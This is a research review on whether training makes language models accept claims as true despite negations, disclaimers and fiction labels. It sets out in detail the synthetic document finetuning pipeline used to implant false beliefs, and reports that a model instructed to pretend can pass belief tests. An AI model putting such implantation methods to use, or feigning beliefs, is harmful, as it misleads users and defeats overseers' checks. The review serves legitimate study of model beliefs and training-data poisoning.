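# Do language models store claims as true regardless of negation, fiction labels and other qualifiers?

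## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

Much of the text that language models learn from contains statements its writers did not present as true, such as denied or corrected claims, fiction, gossip and quoted errors. The hypothesis is that training tends to make a model store a claim as true whatever qualifier accompanies it, even if the model understands the same qualifier in a prompt. A qualifier is any marking that changes how a reader should take a claim, such as the word "not", the label "a novel" or a warning at the top of a page. A May 2026 paper named this effect "negation neglect", but the evidence discussed below does not include its results. If the hypothesis is true, developers who label false documents in a training set instead of deleting them gain less protection against false beliefs in the model than they might expect.

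Take an invented claim, that the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962. It can reach a reader in at least five versions.

| Version | Text | What a careful reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | The Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962. | The bridge probably collapsed in 1962. How probably depends on the source. |
| Negation | The Tarvel Bridge did not collapse in 1962. | The bridge did not collapse that year. It may have done so in another. |
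| Disclaimer | Warning: the report below is false. The Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962. | If the warning deserves trust, there was no such collapse. There may still be a Tarvel Bridge. |
| Fiction | From a novel: Marta was nine when the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962. | The bridge collapsed in the story. Next to nothing follows about the real world. |
| Rumour | People in the valley say, though nobody has confirmed it, that the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962. | Somebody is repeating the claim, which makes it a little more likely than before. |

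The negation and the disclaimer should lower a reader's confidence in the collapse, the novel should leave it roughly unchanged, and the rumour should raise it slightly. A learner that ignored every qualifier would therefore be badly wrong about the denied collapse but only overconfident about the rumoured one, so a result for one kind of qualifier may not hold for another.

The position of a qualifier also matters. "Did not" and "people say" are local qualifiers, which are inside the sentence that makes the claim. The warning and "from a novel" are detached qualifiers, which are outside that sentence and can be far from it. Every version except the negated one contains the exact words "the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962".

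### Training on a text and reading it in a prompt

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a compact account of how such models work. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these through a long chain of computations called layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, and weights θ, training lowers the quantity

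L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence contributes to the sum in the same way as a true one, and a warning before it enters only as part of the context from which the model predicts the sentence. Some critics infer that a next-token predictor cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this inference because the goal of training does not settle how the trained system reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans track the truth in some domains. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

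Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose one chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes and revises news articles, textbook passages and academic papers from that world, and the researchers finetune a second model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Their claims range from the conceivable (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). An implanted claim is a claim, usually false, that finetuning is supposed to make a model accept.

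In-context behaviour is what a model does with text in its prompt. The text affects the computation while it is present, but it doesn't change the weights or carry over to the next conversation. Finetuning does change the weights, and the training text is no longer present when somebody asks the question.

A model can answer differently depending on whether it gets the same information in its prompt or through finetuning. Earlier researchers had found that a model finetuned on a statement like "B's mother is A" often cannot say who A's son is. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences about invented celebrities that always gave the name before the description. They then asked the model for the name that fitted a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model scored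 close to the maximum. After finetuning on the same sentences, it scored near zero because it favoured names that had appeared in the answer position during training. Finetuning alone did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts about 110 categories with nonsense names, but fewer than putting the facts in the prompt did.

Finetuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar, and found that finetuning did better in most models when the test strings came from the language the model had been learning. None of these experiments involved a qualifier, but they show why a model's correct reading of a disclaimer in its prompt is poor evidence of what it would learn from training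 on the same page.

### Inductive bias

Infinitely many general rules fit any finite set of training examples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define a learner's inductive bias as its preference among the rules that fit. To measure this bias, they finetuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort sentences into two classes. In one training set, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a", so a rule about grammar and a rule about word order fitted the data equally well. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. A score of 1 meant that the model consistently followed the grammatical rule, −1 that it consistently followed the word-order rule, and 0 that it favored neither.

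Before running such a test, Warstadt and colleagues checked that the model could learn each rule when the training data fit only that rule. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on little text often passed this check for the grammatical features but still used the superficial rule when the data fit both. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words used the grammatical rule with some regularity. The model therefore needed far more data to rely on a grammatical feature than to represent it.

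The same logic applies to qualifiers. A model trained on an article with a disclaimer can predict the text well by storing either "the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962" or "an article with a disclaimer reported that the Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962". If one model affirms the collapse after training on one such article, the cause may be a badly worded disclaimer, an unusual claim or chance variation in training. To call it a bias, researchers need to show that the model understands the qualifier and still favours the unqualified version across many claims and wordings. They can also measure how strong the bias is, as Warstadt and colleagues did when they replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of their training data with examples that favoured the grammatical rule, to see how much was needed to change the model's preference.

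### Belief, behaviour and probes

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. The term assumes nothing about inner experience. The simplest behavioural standard is consistency under direct questioning. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, counts a model as believing P if it consistently produces P, or text with the same meaning, when asked about it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) look at how a model uses a claim. They say a model has "internalized" the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome to the extent that it sends a traveller looking for the tower to Rome.

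Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. A model that repeats the claim but sets the oven to 350°F has learned only the wording. The researchers also challenged the model by telling it that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

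A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can pass behavioural tests. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes instructing a model to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. The model scored 100 per cent on all four belief measures proposed in an earlier study of SDF, and close to that even with further instructions designed to expose a shallow belief. Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and their model did well on ordinary questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The claims and prompts differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. In finetuning experiments, the tester can leave any instruction to pretend out of the final question, but the model could still be playing a role it picked up during training.

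*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but points out that not every representation is a belief, because beliefs are judged correct or incorrect by whether they are true. A model could, for example, store the bridge's collapse as something that certain texts report, and reproduce it in the right setting, without treating it as a fact about the bridge.

Looking inside the model may help to tell these cases apart. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, to separate true statements from false ones. A linear probe separates them along a single direction in the space of activations, called a truth direction. Slocum and colleagues use probes because a model might act as if a claim were true and still represent it differently from the facts it learned in the ordinary way.

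Herrmann and Levinstein propose four checks on what a probe finds. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that strong belief in "Paris is in France" comes with strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France". It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it when generating text. Slocum and colleagues warn that even a clear difference on a probe may reflect a quirk in the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

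### A weak form and a strong form

Suppose researchers measure how often a model affirms the collapse of the Tarvel Bridge before any finetuning (B₀), after finetuning on plain documents (B_plain), and after finetuning on equally many documents that carry a qualifier (B_q). Then

w = (B_q − B₀) / (B_plain − B₀)

gives the share of the plain documents' effect that survives the qualifier. With invented rates of 5, 85 and 65 per cent, w is 60/80, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the qualifier made no difference, 0 that the model ended where it began, and a negative value that it came to reject the claim more firmly. A careful reader's w would be negative for the negation and the disclaimer, close to 0 for the novel and slightly positive for the rumour. For a claim that a model already rejects, B₀ has almost no room to fall, and a w near 0 is then the best that any learner could show.

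The weak form of the hypothesis is that training underweights qualifiers, meaning that w is higher than the careful reader's value for a wide range of claims and qualifiers, in models that understand those qualifiers in-context. A series of experiments would count against it if training on plain documents implanted a claim and training on qualified ones left the model believing it about as much as a careful reader would. The plain documents are necessary because without them a low B_q might only mean that the training was too short to teach anything.

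The strong form of the hypothesis is that training makes a model represent a claim as true by default, and that the qualifier is at most an extra fact about the document. It predicts a w near 1 and a truth probe that places the qualified claim among the true statements. It would count against the hypothesis if ordinary finetuning produced much less belief when a qualifier was present, or if a probe placed the claim among the false statements. Some evidence already counts against a strong form without exceptions, since Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers reduced belief in the most implausible claims but had little effect on the rest.

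Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a different kind of counterexample. They first taught a model, by example, that definitions carrying one random tag matched the facts in its training data and that definitions carrying another tag did not. In later finetuning, the model absorbed new definitions more when they carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. A model can thus learn to let a label influence what it absorbs, so the strong form can hold only for models that haven't been taught to heed the label.

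### Two failures that look similar

A model may misread "not" in a prompt. For example, if a prompt contains the sentence "The Tarvel Bridge did not collapse in 1962" and asks whether the bridge stood in 1963, the model might answer no. This is a failure of comprehension, and such a model is a poor subject for testing the hypothesis because it could not have learned the correct claim from the text. Researchers can check for this failure by putting the training documents into a prompt and asking the model about them. Slocum and colleagues did so with their disclaimed documents, and the models readily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false.

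Frequency is harder to rule out. If "Tarvel Bridge", "collapsed" and "1962" appear together thousands of times in the training data, a model may produce the combination for that reason alone, whatever the sentences asserted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that mere proximity between words explains why their model partly absorbed even the definitions that contradicted its other training examples. Slocum and colleagues found that some of their finetuned models brought up the implanted subject in conversations that had little to do with it. When asked which false claim they had recently learned, these models sometimes named the implanted one, and they did so about as often when asked for a true claim. The subject's prominence therefore did not show whether the models took the claim to be true.

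A fair test therefore also needs documents that mention the bridge, a collapse and the year 1962 as often as the disclaimed reports do, but without claiming that this bridge collapsed. If a model trained on these documents affirms the collapse as readily as one trained on the reports, association between words explains the result. It also helps to ask about consequences that the documents never state, such as whether a lorry could have crossed the Tarvel Bridge in 1963.

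## How models handle negation and qualifiers in the prompt

Since 2019, researchers have tested how well models understand qualifiers in a prompt, mostly local ones in single sentences. Models finetuned to follow instructions usually understand a plain denial. They do much worse with "might have" or "allegedly", and even recent ones often answer incorrectly when the question itself contains "not".

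### Negation

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave five language models fill-in-the-blank factual sentences, such as "Birds can ___", along with negated versions, such as "Birds cannot ___". The models included two sizes of BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. The larger BERT completed both example sentences with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also named Plato as the person Platonism is *not* named after. The share of facts for which its first choice was the same in both versions ranged from under 1 per cent for birth dates, where the answers to negated sentences were often nonsensical, to 54 per cent for one large group of encyclopedic facts. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the share reached 89 per cent.

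The format was somewhat unfair because the models had to put a word in the blank. Kassner and Schütze also suspected that the training data contained too few negated sentences, so they trained a new BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. The sentences described about 200 subjects using 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. The new model correctly completed about 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen, with and without "not". It correctly completed only about 20 per cent of the unseen sentences that followed from those it had seen, for instance that something is not bad, given that it is good. When they finetuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the unseen ones correctly.

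A model that had dropped the "not" and kept only the pairing of subject and adjective would have given the same completions for "x is ___" and "x is not ___", so it could not have scored as high as 90 per cent on both. At least in this tiny artificial language, training preserved the negation in the sentences themselves, but the model failed to draw conclusions from them.

Early on, larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested several sizes of the open models GPT-Neo and OPT, along with GPT-3 and two models finetuned to follow instructions. Given "An expectorant isn't a type of", the larger GPT-Neo models were more likely than the smaller ones to continue with a wrong word such as "medicine". The error score was still low, under 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it counted only words on a fixed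 list of wrong answers. It rose sharply when the researchers put the true sentence first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), because the models tended to repeat the preceding text. On most tests of whether one sentence follows from another when negation is involved, the models did worse than chance. Only instruction finetuning produced results above chance.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They tested eight models on questions about facts, reasoning problems and images. When a model correctly answered a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?", they checked its answer to a separate prompt, "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city but Madrid would be correct. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was 52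 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models did better this time, at least among Google's Gemma 3 models, where the rate fell from 61 per cent for the smallest to 53 and then 37 per cent for the largest. When models did change their answer, the new one nearly always belonged to the right category, such as another city.

These rates are surprisingly high for such simple questions, but they don't show that current models misread denials half the time. Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake. The task also requires the model to come up with a replacement answer, while a reader of "The Tarvel Bridge did not collapse in 1962" only has to notice that the sentence denies the collapse.

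A model that passes a test with one phrasing of a negation may fail it with another. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically between negation by prefix, as in "unlikely", and by a separate word, as in "not likely", even when the meaning was identical. The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation.

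### Hedges, reports and hypothetical premises

"Mike allegedly worked all night" leaves open whether Mike worked all night. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) combined 100 statements with nine such adverbs, including "supposedly", "reportedly" and "probably". They gave models the hedged statement and asked whether the plain one was true, false or neutral (left open). The right answer was always neutral. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 70 per cent of the time. All the other models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, scored between 4.67 and 38 per cent, while random guessing would score about 33. Human annotators, voting in groups of three on samples from all the study's tests, were right 97.55 per cent of the time.

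A score under 5 per cent is too low for guessing, so at least one model consistently gave a wrong answer. Across their tests, Basmov and colleagues often saw models answer that the second statement followed when it did not, though they also saw the opposite mistake. Results from two versions of GPT-4 suggest that the adverbs caused only some of the errors. The June version made no mistakes on a set of pairs where the second statement did follow (if Princess Mary has had a baby, someone has had a baby). The March version did better than the June version on pairs where it did not follow, even those without an adverb (making a dress does not imply making a long dress). Some of the June version's errors with "allegedly" may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer that the second statement follows.

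Verbs such as "claim", "think" and "hope" are non-factive. "Jane thinks that Bill bought bread" can be true whether or not he did. "Realise" and "know" are factive, because they presuppose that what follows is true. When Basmov and colleagues put statements after verbs of both kinds, GPT-3.5 had trouble telling them apart. With an ordinary prompt, it treated both kinds as signs that the statement was true, and when it reasoned step by step, it treated both as signs against drawing the conclusion. The model seems to have reacted to the extra clause without using the difference between the verbs, since skipping over words like "he claims that" would not have pushed its answers in either direction.

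One difficulty with tests about real people and places is that a model may answer from memory. To avoid this, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, invented their subjects. A model might read that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights and then have to say what the Zogloxians fought for. The researchers rewrote 50 such statements in five ways:

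- with "did not";
- with an expression of strong doubt, such as "it is unlikely that";
- with a modal verb, as in "might have fought";
- as the "if" part of an unreal conditional ("If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, ...");
- as its "would" part ("... the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights").

After each change the text no longer answered the question, and the model should have replied "None".

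GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 handled "did not" well, though a little worse than plain statements. Mixtral was weaker. Most models did noticeably worse with "unlikely", and all of them did much worse with modal verbs and conditionals. They would read that the Zogloxians *might have* fought for women's rights and answer that the Zogloxians had. Telling the models to rely only on the text helped, and asking a second question about whether the text supported the answer helped most of them. Under every prompt the researchers tried, the models still handled denials better than hypothetical statements.

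It is therefore harder to rule out that a model misunderstood its finetuning documents when they contain speculation than when they contain plain denials. However, the models in both studies date from 2023, and newer ones may interpret hedges more accurately.

A model also needs the right words for uncertainty when it writes. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) used controlled stories to test whether models could produce expressions of uncertainty that fitted the evidence. They based the tests on linguists' classifications of such expressions across languages, and found the models' performance limited and not robust. Producing "must have" or "might have" in the right place is a different skill from understanding it, but the result matters for measuring belief. If a finetuned model writes that the bridge "probably"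 collapsed, the word may not reliably show how strongly the model holds the claim.

### Beliefs that a speaker states

A person can also qualify a claim by presenting it as a belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduces KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), a benchmark that tests whether models keep a speaker's belief separate from the facts. It uses 1,000 sentences from ten fields, including history, medicine and law. Half are true, and the other half are false versions of them with a small error. Each sentence is used in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. Some tasks require the model to verify a claim, and others to confirm that somebody holds a belief. A third group involves one person's knowledge of what another knows, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p".

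The fifteen models, from families including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, had the most trouble with a task in which a user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes, whatever p is. On average, the models confirmed the user's belief 92.1 per cent of the time when it was true but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. For example, when a user told GPT-4o that they believed cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o said it could not be determined whether the user believed this. When the false belief belonged to a third person, accuracy was 80.7 per cent, so the models could separate belief from fact but often did not do so for the person they were talking to.

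Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated this task with ten newer open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 expressions, including "believe". With "believe", the models were still 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap widened to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. The five largest models did well on both kinds of claim with statements such as "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points when the stated confidence was 100%.

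The reversal with "seriously doubt" helps explain the errors. A model that checks the claim instead of answering the question about the user's state of mind will tend to reject "I believe" when the claim is false and "I doubt" when it is true. Nguyen and Salim found direct signs of this in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. About 43 per cent of the reasoning texts in their sample mainly checked the fact. On false claims, these texts led to the right answer only 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest.

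They then told the models not to check facts, which raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent across four expressions of positive belief, including "believe" and "think". Requiring the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could evidently do the task but often checked facts instead. A test of the hypothesis that uses a single question with a single wording can therefore make a model's comprehension look much worse than it is.

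### The direction of the errors

In the KaBLE errors, a model that denies that a user believes a false claim ignores the words "I believe" and judges the claim by what it learned in training. The hypothesis predicts a different failure for training, in which the model drops the qualifier and accepts the claim as true. The opposite of the KaBLE error also occurs. Mixtral correctly identified hydrogen as the most abundant element in the universe, but did not challenge a user's false statement about helium when the user claimed to *know* it. Suzgun and colleagues give only a few such examples, and "know" presents a claim as true instead of qualifying it.

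The 2024 study by Basmov and colleagues separates the two influences better because it also tested hedged versions of claims that the models had already learned were true or false. Suppose a model is given one of the sentences below and asked what Bigos or Zorg is. Bigos is a Polish stew, and Zorg is a made-up name.

| Sentence in the prompt | A careful reader | A model that ignores "could have been" | A model that answers from memory |
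|---|---|---|---|
| Bigos could have been a stew. | No answer | A stew | A stew |
| Bigos could have been a cake. | No answer | A cake | A stew |
| Zorg could have been a stew. | No answer | A stew | No answer |

On sentences like these, most models made the most errors when the hedged claim agreed with what they had learned in training, fewer when it was invented, and the fewest when it contradicted their training. A model was thus more likely to ignore the hedge when its training supported the claim. The better scores on contradictory claims are weak evidence that the models handled the hedge correctly, because they also tended to withhold an answer when such claims were plainly asserted. Basmov and colleagues describe the models as frequently right for the wrong reasons. Llama 2, by contrast, often gave the answer it had learned in training, and its scores did not improve on contradictory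 claims.

When the researchers checked GPT-3.5's mistakes on invented subjects by hand, they found that in 94.64 per cent of them the model had ignored the qualifier and answered as if the text had asserted the claim. This figure is weaker evidence of a leaning towards assertion than it appears, because the test left little room for any other mistake. The only correct response was to give no answer, and the model had no memory of the invented subjects to answer from. With real subjects, where a model could also answer from memory, the share was about 48 per cent. The differences in error rates between qualifiers are more informative. The same models that rarely ignored "did not" often ignored "might have", so the leaning towards assertion depends on the qualifier.

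Yoon and colleagues' results are harder to classify, because "Madrid" is both the answer a model would give if it ignored the "not" and the answer it has learned best. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which suggests that they were drawing on prior knowledge. If they had only been ignoring the "not", their confidence in the original answer should have made little difference.

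The researchers also looked inside four of the models, starting with cases where the negation had worked. They compared the activations for the plain and negated questions at the last position before the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the difference pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When they subtracted this direction from the activations for a negated question, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The "not" seems to act as a fairly general signal that weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" from "Spain" and strengthens other candidates of the right kind, such as "Paris". The model fails when the original answer has too much support for the signal to overcome. It also fails more often when the answer it should reject is the one it most often substitutes.

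If this account is right, a model handles "not the capital of Spain" correctly only when the negation outweighs its support for a particular answer. That would explain how a model can respond to "not" in nearly every prompt and still often give the wrong answer. The model would not be recalling the capital and then excluding it, which is roughly how Yoon and colleagues believe people do it. They reduced the failures by finetuning the models with an objective that required a larger shift where the model was more confident in its original answer.

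The errors are therefore systematic, but not all in the same direction. Models tend to treat invented claims as asserted when the qualifier is a modal verb or a conditional. When they know something about a claim, they often answer from that knowledge, and may reject a false claim even when the question was only about who believes it. So how a model handles familiar false claims is a poor guide to how it handles new ones. A model that doesn't conclude from "Bigos could have been a cake" that bigos is a cake may be relying on its memory of bigos, which wouldn't help with the Tarvel Bridge.

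Plain denials are the safest of these qualifiers to use in the finetuning experiments. How a model handles "allegedly", "might have" and conditionals in the prompt needs to be checked separately for each model. Almost all the tests so far put the qualifier in the same sentence as the claim. The main exception is Slocum and colleagues' check of their documents with disclaimers, and the models passed it.

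## Finetuning on documents labelled false

The most direct test of the hypothesis is in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every false document, then finetuned a model on the documents. Interpreting the results requires knowing how synthetic document finetuning works and how well it implants a claim without a warning.

### From an invented world to a finetuned model

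Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, and Slocum and colleagues use it with a few changes.

1. The researchers start with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the claim is true. One of their claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. The description credits the discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi, and adds brain scans and a study of 14 million trades.
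2. They reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind and writes them.
4. A language model criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
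6. They finetune a model to predict this text, much as in pretraining.

The description has to be detailed so that the documents agree on what the claim implies. For instance, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year might no longer last 365 days. The tag and the web pages make the finetuned model less likely to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. The model isn't trained to predict the tag, which serves only as context for the document that follows.

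The documents average about 500 tokens each, so a full set of 40,000 has about 20 million tokens. Writing a full set with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80 per claim.

Slocum and colleagues mostly finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on one claim at a time. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the finetuned model uses

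W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Training changes only B and A. The number r is the rank of the correction, and Slocum and colleagues normally set it to 64. For a matrix of 8,000 by 8,000, that means training about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million. Even a rank of 1 implanted claims well if the model went through the documents ten times instead of once, so a false belief does not require a large change to the model.

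The researchers also varied the documents to see what made them effective at instilling belief. Consistency with the invented world and direct statements of the claim helped a great deal, while realism mattered much less. An error by Wang and colleagues also suggests that consistency matters. They first reported that revising the drafts greatly increased belief, but later found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the invented world, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

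Slocum and colleagues compared their varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context. The paraphrases worked about as well when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but the varied documents did much better when the model had to use the claim in other reasoning.

One of these variations comes close to testing a qualifier. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or missing. A careful reader gives more weight to a named expert at a well-known institution than to an anonymous page, but the model believed the claim about as strongly in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

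### Plausible and absurd claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, which they sorted into four classes by how much they expected the model's existing knowledge to interfere with implanting them.

| Class | Claims | Example | What stands against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Some honeybees break the sound barrier when defending their colony. | Basic knowledge of the world |
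| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. | Knowledge that becomes relevant on closer inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution. | Reports of the real event in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days and never put it into effect. | Nothing in the training data |

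Three of the tests check whether a model uses a claim when the question does not mention it. The baking questions described earlier include an example of each. Writing the oven code is a downstream task, the safety rules are a causal implication, and the maintenance budget is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation in which the claim affects the answer only after several steps.

When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim built the supposed effect into its design and cited Dr Marconi's research. Training on the false law of gravity changed another model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

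Besides using the challenges described earlier, the researchers challenged the belief by asking the model to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim. Claude Sonnet 4 was the model's opponent in the debate and also judged the answers in most of the tests. To judge an answer, it received descriptions of the true and false versions of events and decided which one the answer fitted better.

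Outside the egregious class, the implanted claims held up well. For example, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but the finetuned model said it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. During the debate, it defended this result by citing details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. When the researchers told it that its answer contained a false belief and asked it to find the mistake, it quibbled over a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. The original model, with the false claim in its prompt, gave the same wrong answer at first but corrected it when asked to find the mistake.

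Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found that its answers hardly depended on how long it reasoned, up to 1,200 tokens. It rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through, even when instructed to look for contradictions.

Belief in egregiously false claims was less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Wang and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their strictest test, they showed a model both the true and the false description and asked which was more likely to be true. Belief in the false claims on this test fell steadily from the most plausible class to the least plausible.

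Slocum and colleagues then tried to predict which claims the model would believe after finetuning. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were only weak predictors. A better predictor was the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating this probability to belief after finetuning. For most measures of belief, r² was near 0.6, so the curve accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims.

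The relationship is strong, but it rests on 24 claims and leaves much unexplained. The hand-made classes are also rough. The egregious class includes bees breaking the sound barrier, but also the claim that programmers often mark sections of code with an "ignore below" comment, which is wrong but not absurd. The 0.6 figure comes from training on documents without a disclaimer, so it does not directly show how plausibility changes a disclaimer's effect.

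### A warning on every document

Slocum and colleagues first put a generic disclaimer at the top of each document, a single sentence stating that the document was synthetic and had been added to the training data to make language models believe something false. A second version added a disclaimer specific to the claim, which summarised the invented world and identified which parts were false. Both are what this report calls detached qualifiers, and the document below them asserted the claim as plainly as before.

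Both disclaimers reduced belief in the egregious claims, but the researchers report little or no effect for the other classes. This is more striking for the specific disclaimer, because it identifies the false statements before the document makes them. A reader of the generic disclaimer knows that something is false but might not know what.

The model may have paid too little attention to a label written as a plain sentence, so the researchers tried a more noticeable one that announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". It worked no better than the others outside the egregious class.

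They also tried the warning in training text made up of invented conversations, in which a user asked a question and an assistant gave an answer that agreed with the false claim. In an earlier experiment without warnings, such conversations had implanted claims as effectively as documents, as long as the model was trained to predict both sides of the conversation. They put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It reduced belief slightly more in the user's message, but in both places it affected only the egregious claims.

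The model understood these warnings when it read them in a prompt. The original Llama model also recognized many of the documents *without* a warning as artificial. When asked to rate how machine-written 40 documents per claim looked, it rated those for most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning. Finetuning on the documents without a warning still changed its beliefs. The finetuned models rated the documents about their own claim as more realistic than the original model had. For the Kansas vote and one other claim about a past event, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

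Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model that knew about SDF would resist it. They finetuned one model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before training it on the false documents. They put the same article in the prompt of other models that had already been trained on the false documents. Neither approach reduced belief in the implanted claims.

These results fit the central prediction of the hypothesis. The model became much more confident in the more plausible claims, about as confident as when finetuned without the warnings, even though the warnings should have made it less confident.

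### Instructions to pretend

One other kind of label did keep the model from believing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues finetuned it on conversations that opened with a system prompt, text that sets the model's instructions before the user's first message. In this prompt, they gave the invented description, labelled it as false, and told the model to pretend during the conversation that it was true. The assistant's replies agreed with the false claim, as in the other training conversations. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe even the plausible claims.

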